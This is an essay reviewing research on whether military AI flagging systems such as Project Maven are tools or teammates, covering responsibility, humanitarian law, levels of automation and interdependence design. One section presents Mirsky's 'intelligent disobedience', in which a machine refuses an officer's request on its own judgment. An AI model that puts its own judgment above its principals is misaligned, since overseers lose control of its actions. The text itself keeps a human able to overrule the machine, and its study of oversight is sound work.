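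Groom and Nass put particular weight on trust, which they thought required both parties to understand that a breach would affect them both. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) makes a similar point about vulnerability. If a detector misses a launcher, soldiers may die and the analyst may face an inquiry and years of regret, but nothing happens to the detector. Engineers may train a system with mathematical "rewards", but it doesn't care whether it gets them. The article criticizes engineers' tendency to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which are easier to calculate but leave out what failure means to the person who suffers it.

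Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration", which they say assumes two parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches its goals, but at least one human always chooses those goals, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. They have workplaces in mind, where the employer will usually own the AI "co-worker", and they regard such systems as an extension of capital, not labour.

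Project Maven fits this account. The Pentagon chose what the first detector would look for, and an analyst who wanted it to find something else, such as ambulances, could not have changed that through persuasion. But the origin of the goals can't be what matters, because soldiers don't choose the aims of a war either, and they are certainly members of a team. A better distinction is that a soldier can adopt an order as a commitment, object to it, refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, and explain afterwards what they did and why, whereas a detector has only been set to find launchers.

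Carter-Browne and colleagues think the argument is circular, because it defines teammates as human and then finds that machines don't qualify. They separate emotional trust, which they agree AI doesn't have, from a judgement about whether someone is competent and dependable. Software could make that judgement by recording how well each person performs and estimating how likely they are to manage the next task. They argue that AI can also be vulnerable, in the sense that it may need a colleague's work and not get it. In a footnote, they suggest that an AI teammate could detect that a drunken sailor's performance had dropped below a threshold and respond as programmed, but if it wasn't monitoring the sailor, the sailor's mistakes would damage its work.

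This reply is a good answer to the claim that no machine could be a teammate. An AI that keeps track of its colleagues and adapts to their failings would do much of what people want from trust. The new definition of vulnerability is weaker, because it would also cover a printer, which depends on somebody to load its paper. The reply also doesn't show that a system that flags items for analysts is a teammate. Carter-Browne and colleagues say that some AIs "will simply be tools", and a detector that keeps no record of its analysts has neither kind of trust.

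### Does an analyst need a humanlike partner?

Even if engineers could make software more like a colleague, it might not help. In *Do We Need "Teaming" to Team with a Machine?*, Haimson, Paul and colleagues (2019) asked whether it would help in intelligence analysis, the work that flagging systems serve. They imagined an assistant considerably more capable than a detector, which would know what an analyst was looking for, choose and run the right searches across text and images, follow up promising results, and learn new routines by watching.

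They then took a well-known list of what makes human teams effective, drawn from two decades of research, and considered whether each item would matter for the analyst and the assistant. Several items would matter. The analyst and the assistant should each be able to spot the other's errors, and each needs some idea of what information the other requires.

Other items made less sense when applied to machines. Good human teammates take over work when a colleague has too much, but a computer doesn't get overloaded the way a person does, and the two would mostly do different jobs anyway. Mutual trust protects people against colleagues who might put their own interests first, and software has no interests. Haimson and colleagues also doubted that people feel the same things towards a machine as towards a person, even when they behave similarly towards both. They suggested that designers start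 with the functions the joint work requires, and copy human teamwork only where it is the best way to provide them.

The paper offers reasoning but no experiment, so it can't show that analysts would do worse with a humanlike assistant. The experiments on perceived teammates, in which a shared grade led students to defer to a worthless ranking, give some reason to worry that they might. The paper's advice is useful whether one calls the system a tool or a teammate. An analyst whose detector keeps marking water tankers by mistake needs a quick way to correct it, whether or not the correction feels like a conversation.

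A supporter of teaming could accept nearly all of this, and the National Academies committee also saw no need for AI to resemble a human. The remaining dispute is whether "team" is a helpful name for these functions or encourages people to expect everything else a human colleague would provide.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The third argument is that if everybody has been calling the software a teammate, each person will find it easier to feel that some of the blame for a mistake belongs to it. Such a mistake would occur if the truck was a water tanker, but the software labelled it a launcher, the analyst agreed, and an officer ordered a strike that killed the driver.

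The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that only humans are legally and morally liable. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, quotes him urging designers to stop portraying machines as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and describe them as powerful appliances. He calls these "supertools", and his examples include spelling correction and digital camera controls. According to the review, calling machines teammates leads to unclear responsibility, which the term "supertools" helps to clarify.

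There is some evidence for this from technology companies. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, report interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large firms about when they had used language models in their work and when they had held back. The interviewers didn't introduce the words "tool" and "teammate", but the distinction came up repeatedly. When people treated the model as a tool, a named human was responsible for the result, and reviewers and checkpoints were easy to arrange. Those who treated it as a partner in reasoning were unsure who was responsible for an error. Some teams delayed or abandoned systems that worked well technically because they couldn't settle who was responsible.

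The same people liked having a "teammate" for brainstorming, as long as a human clearly made the final judgement. So the trouble came from unclear ownership, which the word "teammate" made more likely but not inevitable. The interviewees were also software staff thinking ahead about products, so the interviews don't show how anyone assigns blame after a death.

Experiments on blame suggest the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. It wasn't clear which member had caused the mistake. The human's partner was sometimes another human and sometimes an AI. People held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They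 did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

The data best fitted the explanation that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less able to have done otherwise. Everyone in these studies read about a "team", yet they still treated the AI much as they would treat equipment. But the studies compared an AI partner with a human one, not a "teammate" with a "tool", so they can't show what effect the choice of word has. The results may also not carry over from bank loans to air strikes.

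The interview and experimental findings may both be correct, because people can be vague about responsibility while designing a system and still be quick to blame the nearest human when it fails. That would be worse than vagueness alone, since participants in the experiments blamed the human even though nothing in the story showed that the human had done anything wrong.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

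The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. Observations published with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) explain what this means for decision support software. The ICRC promotes and interprets this law, and the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote the report.

Whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack on the truck must make several judgements. The truck must be a lawful target at that moment, and a launcher that its crew has wrecked and abandoned may no longer be one. If there is a clinic next door, the rule of proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated from the strike. The attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and base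 their decisions on an assessment of the information available from all sources.

An officer cannot answer any of these questions from a confidence score, and even a high score does not show who is in the clinic. The ICRC accepts that people may use software in making these judgements, and that it may help them take more information into account. But it thinks that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the duty to assess the available information.

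The ICRC also wants users to have time to think and to be able to understand the output, challenge it, and check it against another source. These conditions are harder to meet with machine learning, because the software derives its own rules from examples and may fail in ways that no test predicted. The ICRC points out that slowing down, which US Army guidance calls "tactical patience", is itself a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

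None of this makes it illegal to call the software a teammate, and an officer can't escape responsibility by pointing to a human colleague's advice either. But a human analyst who recklessly labels a tanker as a launcher may have to answer for it alongside the officer, whereas no court can try a detector and no commander can discipline it. If people assign part of the blame to the detector, nobody bears that part. This seems to be the best reason for avoiding the word "teammate" in orders and manuals, whatever its merits in a laboratory.

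### What the word "tool" can hide

People who study military AI also object to the word "tool", because it suggests that a person makes the decision and the software only carries it out, when the software may already have strongly influenced that decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary even of the word "support", because using it assumes that the software strengthens the human's role. They describe agency as distributed between humans and machines.

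Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between officer and software rather than belonging wholly to either. In Bode's account, some arrangements leave more room for human choice and others leave more for the machine, with a spectrum in between. US and British military documents, by contrast, tend to assume a hierarchy in which people direct AI and benefit from it. They divide tasks according to what humans and machines each do best, as though the machine could take over its share without changing the human's.

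The truck example shows why that assumption is doubtful. Before an officer sees the truck, other people have chosen the object classes and threshold that determine what the software flags, and another program may have ranked the available weapons. The officer can reject the strike, but can't consider a launcher that the software didn't flag or an option that isn't on the list. Holland Michel's report warns that when one system merges many steps that people used to take separately, the only decision left to the user may be whether to rely on it.

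Bode adds that ordinary pressures push the balance towards the machine. There is too much data to read, people tend to defer to automated outputs, and armies want to act faster than their opponents. Crews of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire, and officers reportedly often took little longer to approve Lavender's recommendations. Such a person may be there mainly for appearance's sake and still take the blame. Bode uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The people who blamed the human half of the bank's team fit this pattern.

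This is a strong objection to complacency about tools, but it doesn't show that the software is a teammate. The theory that Bode draws on counts anything that takes part in a process as an actor. By that standard, a hill that blocks a radio signal is also an actor in the battle. Bode also denies that machines have agency separate from people, because people designed them and made choices about values in the process. If that is right, one can trace the detector's influence on the officer back to the people who labelled the images, set the threshold, bought the system and decided how fast the unit should work.

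That gives investigators more people to question, but it doesn't make their job easy. International law holds individuals accountable, and it may be hard to apply when a dozen people have each contributed a little and none of them intended the result. Legal scholars call this a responsibility gap. Bode advises armed forces to work out, task by task, where the balance between human and machine lies, and to worry less about software that sorts data than about software that nominates targets.

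The ICRC has a similar concern, although it uses the other side's vocabulary. It writes that decision support systems "must remain tools", which is a demand about how armed forces design and use them. A unit fails to meet that demand if its officers have no second source, can't question the output and get only a few seconds for each target, even if the manual calls the software a tool.

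## Views that reject the choice between tool and teammate

Some researchers think that deciding whether a flagging system is a tool or a teammate would settle very little. One group of engineers looks at how the analyst and the software depend on each other at each step. The philosopher Nathan Wood suggests that soldiers treat such software roughly as they treat a working dog, which ranks above equipment and below a human colleague. The engineers and Wood still use the word "teammate" freely, usually for what they would like machines to become, but most of their advice would apply whether or not the software was one.

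### What the analyst and the software need from each other

The engineers' account comes mainly from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines someone as dependent if they lack something they would need to do a job competently alone, such as a skill, knowledge or time. It then defines interdependence as the set of relationships through which people and machines manage their dependencies when they do a job together.

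Some of these dependencies are required and others are optional. The analyst's reliance on the detector is required, because no analyst can watch all the video. A remark from the software that the same truck was in the same place yesterday would be optional but helpful. People often volunteer such information, for example that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional dependencies.

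Help also creates new dependencies. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then needs some means of controlling where the dog goes. Similarly, a detector deals with unwatched footage, but the analyst then needs to know what it tends to miss. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) criticises the belief that automation reduces staffing, training and errors, and points out that operators take on the extra job of monitoring the automation.

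For joint work, Johnson and colleagues want people and machines to have three properties:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task.
- Predictability: each acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, whether by an order or by something as mild as a warning.

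Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, stress that all three properties should run in both directions between people and machines, and that machines are particularly bad at observing people. A phone, for example, becomes much more useful once it can detect where its owner is and which way they are facing. But a designer shouldn't simply maximise the three properties, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

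One of Johnson and Vera's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The original model bumped around the room at random. A later one built a map, which let it clean more efficiently, show its owner which areas it had covered, estimate how long a job would take and run on a schedule. Johnson and Vera call the owner the vacuum's teammate. Few owners would say that, but the improvements don't depend on the label. This is good evidence that designers can make progress without settling whether a machine is a tool or a teammate.

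### An interdependence table for the truck

Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a design method that uses an interdependence analysis table. The designer divides the job into steps and lists what each step requires. For each step, the designer considers different arrangements, in which one party performs the step and the other supports it, and gives each party a colour.

The colours mean different things for the two roles. A performer is green if it can do the step alone, yellow if it can do so but not fully reliably, orange if it has some of the ability needed but not enough, and red if it has none. A supporter is green if its help would save effort, yellow if it would make the result more reliable, orange if the performer can't manage without it, and red if the supporter can't help at all.

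Here is such a table for the truck with the rocket launcher. "Software" means the detector and the map display together. The colours are judgements based on public descriptions of Maven, and a unit with its own test results might choose different ones.

| Step | Software performs | Analyst supports | Analyst performs | Software supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: search all the footage for possible launchers | Yellow: misses some | Yellow if watching the video, red if not | Orange: can watch only a little of it | Orange: has to cover the rest |
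| Identify: tell a launcher from a water tanker | Yellow: mislabels some | Yellow: can correct the label | Yellow: also makes mistakes | Yellow: gives a second opinion |
| Confirm: weigh other sources and judge whether the launcher is in use | Red: the detector has only the image | Orange: would have to do the judging | Yellow: the sources may be thin or old | Green: puts the sources on one map |
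| Report: tell those who need to know | Green: can send a label and location | Yellow: can add that the launcher looks abandoned | Green: can write the report | Green: can fill in the time and coordinates |

The table shows where nobody can catch a mistake, as when the software searches a feed that no analyst is watching. A unit could catch some of these mistakes by having someone watch a random sample of the unflagged footage. The table also has to change with the design. If a language model learned to compare the sources competently, the red cell in the third row would change, and the designer would have to reconsider who supports whom.

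Designers then work out which properties each arrangement requires. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. When unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld screen with a yes-or-no question, and if nobody answered in time, it decided for itself. The person had to be able to see the obstacle (observability), the answer had to change what the robot did (directability), and the person had to be able to rely on the robot to ask before proceeding (predictability).

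The equivalent for identifying the truck would be that the analyst sees the picture as well as the label, can stop the report by rejecting the label, and knows which cases the software will refer. An ordinary detector does badly on the last of these. Fong's robot asked for help when it was unsure, whereas a detector discards a truck that scores just below its threshold without alerting the analyst. An analyst's opinion is probably most useful close to the threshold. A separate list of near misses would help, but the analyst would have more images to check.

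The main practical evidence for the method comes from a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held in 2013. Twenty-six teams guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as driving a vehicle and attaching a hose to a tap. Johnson's team used the method and won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by replaying a recording of a successful attempt. This kept failing because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during playback. Playing the recording step by step let the operator spot a bad grip, but any failure still meant starting again, so the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest's hose tasks, eight of the 50 recorded sequences failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

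The teams in the contest differed in many other ways, and the method's inventors were the ones using it, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. The hose story still shows how automating a whole step can remove the chance to catch an error. But the operator had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while an analyst with hundreds of flags to check has far less time for each truck.

### The case against levels of autonomy

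The same school has long argued against describing machines by their level of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues point out that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A single number can't show how much of each a machine has. A detector can scan video for hours without help but can't choose where to look. NASA's engineers kept tight control over early Mars rovers that could have done more by themselves, because a failure would have been so expensive. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies.

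A single number also doesn't show which function it describes. A system that a contractor calls "level 4" might recommend one label for a truck or one weapon to destroy it with. Parasuraman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring four functions separately on the ten-level scale, so the objection applies mainly to people who ignore that part of their model.

Rating a machine's level of autonomy on each of four functions still leaves out who depends on whom and what happens when the machine fails. Suppose two detectors search for boats, and spray on the lens makes part of the video unreadable. One warns the analyst, while the other draws no boxes. Both have the same level on every function, but only the first lets the analyst know that there may be boats it can't detect. Bradshaw and colleagues use David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that fail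 to give people this kind of information.

In July 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, its retired generals and admirals, technologists and academics agreed unanimously that the definitions were irrelevant to the real problems. Many functions run at once during a mission, and the division of work between human and machine may change from moment to moment for each one, so it makes little sense to assign a whole vehicle to one level. The task force also thought it had been unproductive for planners to treat the levels as stages through which machines should advance.

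Sheridan never meant the original scale to be used that way. In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the scale to guide designers. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote a later article in which Sheridan denied that the levels were ever "a prescription for designing automation".

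### What levels are still good for

Mica Endsley, a psychologist and engineer, and David Kaber, an engineer, defend levels of automation for drawing attention to the middle of the scale. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they explored a range of levels in a simulated control task. Designers had traditionally given each task either to a person or to a machine. Intermediate levels might keep operators involved enough to know what was going on if the automation failed.

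The problem they were trying to solve remains. Endsley calls it the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. As automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. But even Endsley does not think choosing the right level of automation is enough. In Endsley's model in *From Here to Autonomy*, the level is one of several design choices, including the interface.

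Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, proposes using the two approaches at different stages of design. Designers would use levels early, when considering which functions people and machines could each take and the possible consequences. They would use the interdependence table later, for detailed design and testing prototypes. Kaber accepts that levels also need fuller descriptions of how people respond to them.

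Others would abandon levels of automation altogether. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reply to Kaber that the model has "questionable predictive value", and they doubt that existing data on human performance can guide design in complex workplaces. Kaber reports that Cummings, another contributor to the debate, saw levels as useful in design only for classifying systems.

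Classifying software by level is still useful in military work. Before anyone designs a screen, a commander and a lawyer have to decide whether the software may send a report, or an order to fire, without a person's approval. The difference between levels 5 and 6 expresses that decision in terms both can understand. A level doesn't predict how well the analyst will perform, and a contract that specified only a level could leave the analyst without a clear picture of the situation. The critics are right about design and prediction, but they haven't shown that armed forces should stop using levels to state what a machine may do without permission.

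### People as handlers

All this assumes that designers can make the software observable and predictable enough. That is difficult with neural networks, because even an expert may be unable to explain why a particular truck scored 0.55. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers can still work responsibly with such systems, because armies have always worked with animals whose minds nobody can inspect. Wood wants people to think of themselves as the system's handlers rather than its users.

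Wood prefers this comparison to two others that military writers have used. Some liken unpredictable AI to child soldiers, which Wood thinks brings in too many other moral problems and exaggerates how erratic the machines are. Others compare a person and an AI together to a centaur, half human and half horse. But a centaur is a single creature, and Wood is concerned with machines that may do something their human partner didn't intend.

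On this view, trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, despite understanding its behavior much less. Tank commanders likewise sometimes feel that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. Wood also distinguishes several kinds of trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A targeting system might be capable and reliable at finding vehicles but take no account of nearby civilians, so asking whether it is "trustworthy" in general isn't very useful.

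The handler model is demanding for an armed force. Handlers should be present while engineers train the system, so that they see the data, the system's mistakes and how the engineers correct them. They should also try to trick or break the system themselves. Wood compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. In the field, handlers decide when it is safe to "take off the leash", and must stop a strike if they think it would be unlawful or too dangerous. Afterwards, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

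Handlers also answer for what the system does, much as a dog's handler answers for a bite. That seems fair if they know the system well and have the power and time to stop it. If they don't, calling an analyst a handler could make the analyst the "moral crumple zone" that Bode warns about, blamed for a threshold someone else chose.

### Where the comparison with dogs fails

Wood concedes several important differences between dogs and AI. A dog's mistake affects one place, whereas networked software can repeat the same mistake across many weapons at once. A handler also has to watch for different signs, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy and software through programming errors, poor training data or enemy interference. A single software error may point to a much wider fault. Finally, a dog can be sincere towards its handler, but it is unclear what sincerity would mean in an AI.

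Another problem is that soldiers may become attached to the machines. They have become fond of much simpler ones, and one soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. Since part of the reason for using robots is to spare people such risks, Wood suggests pairing a handler with the program rather than the vehicle that carries it. If the vehicle is destroyed, the handler can load the same program into another.

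The argument from familiarity also has a weakness. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that owners who trust their pets aren't always good at predicting what the pets will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. An analyst's feel for a detector could be badly wrong if it came from experience in a place where real targets were far more common.

Wood wants handlers to see the AI as a collaborator whether or not it is one, partly so that they remember it can behave unexpectedly. But the students in Nass and colleagues' experiment became more deferential when they felt they were on a team with a computer. Perhaps thinking of the software as a dog would make people warier than thinking of it as a colleague. Wood calls the approach a sketch and offers no experiment to settle this.

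*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more senior role for the human than that of a handler. Western armies often use "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues think people could increasingly command robots this way instead of controlling them closely. This might suit a robot that can plan, but a detector can't act on a commander's purpose until someone translates it into object classes and a threshold.

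### Software with thousands of handlers

The Maven Smart System fits poorly with the model of one handler working with one dog. It has more than 100,000 users, and most analysts receive models that other people have trained, an arrangement Wood warns against. An update can also change a detector's behaviour overnight, so that what an analyst has learned from experience about how it behaves no longer applies.

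Even an attentive analyst would struggle to notice some changes. In the earlier worked example, 495 of the detector's 587 flags were wrong. Suppose an update raised the share of harmless objects that it flags from 5% to 7%, while it still caught 92 of the 100 targets. It would then produce 785 flags, 693 of them wrong. An analyst who checked 20 flags a day would see about 18 wrong ones instead of 17, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. If 1,000 analysts did the same and the unit pooled their results, they would see nearly 800 more wrong flags a day, and the change would be obvious. For software used on this scale, handlers can get some of the knowledge Wood wants them to have only from shared records.

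Maven's closest equivalent to a handler was probably the person who tuned the algorithms alongside the analysts in Somalia. A unit could appoint a few such specialists to test each new version on local footage, try to fool it, collect the analysts' rejections and switch it off if necessary. This would preserve much of what Wood asks for in training and repair but lose the close pairing of one person with one system. It would also divide responsibility. The specialists could answer for the decision to use a model in a particular place, but only the people who trained and approved it centrally could reasonably answer for a fault that appeared everywhere at once.

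## How much a flagging system decides for itself

A unit that appoints handlers for its software needs to know what the software would do without them. For the Maven Smart System, this varies by function, so the table below rates each of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished on the ten-level scale. The levels are estimates from public descriptions, mainly CSIS's account of the Pentagon's demonstrations, and a unit may configure its version differently.

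| Function | What the software does | What a person does | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information: detection and labelling | Draws and labels boxes as imagery arrives | Accepts or rejects a label afterwards | 7 for the box, 5 for a confirmed label |
| Analysing information: finding patterns | Answers questions about many detections and documents | Asks the question and judges the answer | 4, but about 7 for tools that run by themselves |
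| Selecting a decision: ranking weapons and courses of action | Lists the options in order | Compares them and picks one | 3 or 4 |
| Carrying out the decision: ordering a strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order | 5 |

### Evidence for the scores

The software draws a box around the truck without anyone's approval, and the analyst then sees it on the screen, which matches level 7. The label scores lower because it is only a suggestion until an analyst validates it. When the software leaves a launcher unmarked, the analyst normally gets no notice, which is closer to level 9.

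People probably never check most detections individually. Markham (2026), in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, told a congressional subcommittee that the imagery side of Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the imagery agency NGA, spoke of millions a day (MeriTalk, 2025). At ten seconds each, checking three million detections would take about 1,000 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Markham also said that automated tools for spotting changes, features and patterns do about 30% of NGA's basic analytic work.

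Pattern analysis mostly starts with a user's question, and the software offers an answer that the user can ignore, so level 4 fits. NGA has wanted to go further, and in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth described future models that would flag anomalies, such as a truck where nobody expected one or a weapons plant that had suddenly gone quiet. To find anomalies, software needs a picture of what is normal rather than a list somebody wrote of objects such as launchers, so it has more influence over what analysts look at. Whitworth still expected people to set the priorities and to look for corroboration before they called anything an enemy target.

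For weapons, the software ranks the options and the user compares them, which is level 3. It becomes level 4 in practice if the user considers only the top option, and there may be little time to consider the rest. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. By his figures, planning time per strike fell from about four working hours to 14 seconds.

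Sankar also denied that AI picks the targets, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. Both accounts could be accurate if the software proposed targets and people approved them, but "picking" would then mean only the final approval.

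Ordering the strike is level 5, because the software passes on the order only after a person gives it. CSIS describes no arrangement in which a strike goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, which would be level 6. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That is about 340 a day, so the approvals must have been quick or spread among many people.

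### A high score for a small job

O'Neill and colleagues count a machine as a teammate only if it reaches at least level 5. By that rule, Maven could be a teammate when it draws boxes, would be a tool when it ranks weapons, and might just qualify as a teammate when it transmits an order. This is strange, because choosing a weapon takes more judgement than drawing a box or sending a message.

The box scores highest because a mistaken one is easy to ignore, so nobody needs to approve it before it appears on the screen. Everybody wants a person to approve firing a rocket. A system's level on a function therefore partly reflects how much harm a mistake would do, and is a poor guide to how capable the software is.

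Self-determination also depends on how much the machine can choose. The detector starts whenever video arrives and completes each box without help, but its choices are very limited. It can label an object "truck" or "launcher" but cannot choose to search another valley. The ranking algorithm has more options but less freedom to act on them. Neither has much self-determination, which favours the tool view for the functions in the table. The tool view is harder to defend when software both makes a product and sends it out.

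### Intelligence that no human has touched

On 3 June 2025, Whitworth announced that NGA had adopted a standard frame for AI-made products that carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (Freedberg 2025, Breaking Defense). GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and maps. Whitworth said that no human hands were involved in making the products or even in sending them out. He called this "new and different", but gave no date for the first product.

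Software fills in the label for each product, and a matrix in the label shows whether a machine worked out what was in the image or disseminated the result. NGA would not release an example or the full wording, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical product is a marked image, a count of vehicles or a written assessment. Whitworth said combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know about the machine's role so they could judge the risk and ask further questions.

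If a machine does both the analysis and the dissemination, the product is at about level 7, because the system acts and then informs people through the label. But the scale's designers had in mind a person who supervises the machine. Here the person informed may be a president with no time to inspect the image and no way to tell a launcher from a tanker.

NGA tries to control the quality of such work earlier, by accrediting models. It has set criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and created a standard "model card" that describes a model and its performance. By May 2025, it had accredited two models, one from Maven and one from another part of the intelligence community, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation applies to a model in general, so an accredited model can still be wrong about a particular truck.

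Whitworth said that a model used for targeting, warnings or the safety of navigation might have to be "humble enough" to accept a human check. This suggests that NGA did not mean products untouched by humans to lead directly to a strike. But a commander may receive one while planning a strike, and a label does not ensure that the commander's staff will find a second source.

### Does more independence make a teammate?

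These products are awkward for the view that such systems are tools, because nobody seems to be using them. Many tools do work unattended, as automatic weather stations do, so the view can be defended. But in military statements the word "tool" usually comes with the assurance that a person has looked at the output, and this defense gives up that assurance.

Machine-generated products are no easier to fit into the view of software as a teammate. Readers depend on the software, but it doesn't depend on them while it runs. Whitworth wants veteran analysts to be "coaches and mentors" to the models, but the models would depend on those analysts for training, not when a commander uses the product. Human analysts also send reports to people they have never met and are still their colleagues, but a reader can call the analyst and ask why the report says "launcher". The reader of a machine-generated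 product has to ask someone who didn't write it.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, explains better when extra latitude would make a machine a good teammate. The model is a guide dog that refuses to cross a road when a car is coming, even though its handler has told it to go. In Mirsky's account, a machine capable of this would have to go through five steps. For the truck, they might look like this:

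1. It has a standing goal, such as sparing civilians.
2. It understands the immediate request, which is to find a weapon that can destroy the truck.
3. It infers the officer's plan, which is to strike within minutes.
4. It checks the plan against both goals, and finds a clinic next to the truck.
5. It suggests waiting or using a smaller weapon, asks for clarification or, if necessary, refuses.

The flagging system's freedom to act without approval is useful because the system takes into account what the officer is trying to do. A machine that produced and sent intelligence without regard to any reader could need just as little approval and would be more independent, but that would not make it more of a teammate.

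Mirsky's own scale of autonomy supports this. At its top level, the machine has no human instructions to override and can disobey only its mission. The ten-level scale also ends with a computer that ignores the human. So beyond some point, making a machine more independent leaves it and the human less to cooperate on.

Mirsky offers an argument and examples but does not test whether military teams would do better with machines that can refuse. A refusal helps only when the machine is right. If a system mistook a warehouse for a clinic, an officer would need a way to overrule it quickly.

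### What language models and agents add

Language models bring Maven closer to Mirsky's five steps because they can handle written requests as well as images. They can also do more of the staff's work. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on a BBC investigation, describes how Claude and other language models used data from satellite and drone imagery to help identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. An NGA official quoted by CSIS credits such models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

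Palantir's documentation also describes a studio in which users build assistants that draw on their organisation's data. Some of these are agents, programs in which a language model carries out several steps and uses other software. During the Iran war, data scientists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in Maven within two weeks. One picked out incoming State Department cables that might affect the command's access to bases or airspace, and summarised them. Another summarised the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the 33 were still in use months later. All these figures come from one official's interview, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026).

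Whether such software starts work unprompted depends on what counts as a prompt. A chat assistant starts work when someone asks it a question. The cable tool appears to need no new question for each cable, because someone specified in advance what it should look for. Software could also identify a problem that nobody at the command had mentioned and begin to work on it. Public accounts of Maven give good evidence of chat assistants and of standing instructions such as the cable tool's, but no clear example of software setting its own task. The command also used a Palantir product called AI Hivemind, which coordinates and retrains agents. Software may therefore assign work to other software, so a person's original instruction could be several steps away from the result.

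The closest thing in Maven to a machine that flags problems with a target is a set of tools Palantir developed after a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that old intelligence had listed the site as military. The tools re-check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers missed, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* says that the company used AI agents for this, at a step in the targeting process that Palantir doesn't run.

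An agent that warned "this compound now has a playground" would be doing what a good colleague does, but with very little autonomy, because people would still decide. Such warnings are a better reason to think of software as a teammate than any number of unapproved boxes. The agent would need imagery newer than the faulty record, and there is no published evidence yet of how many errors these tools catch.

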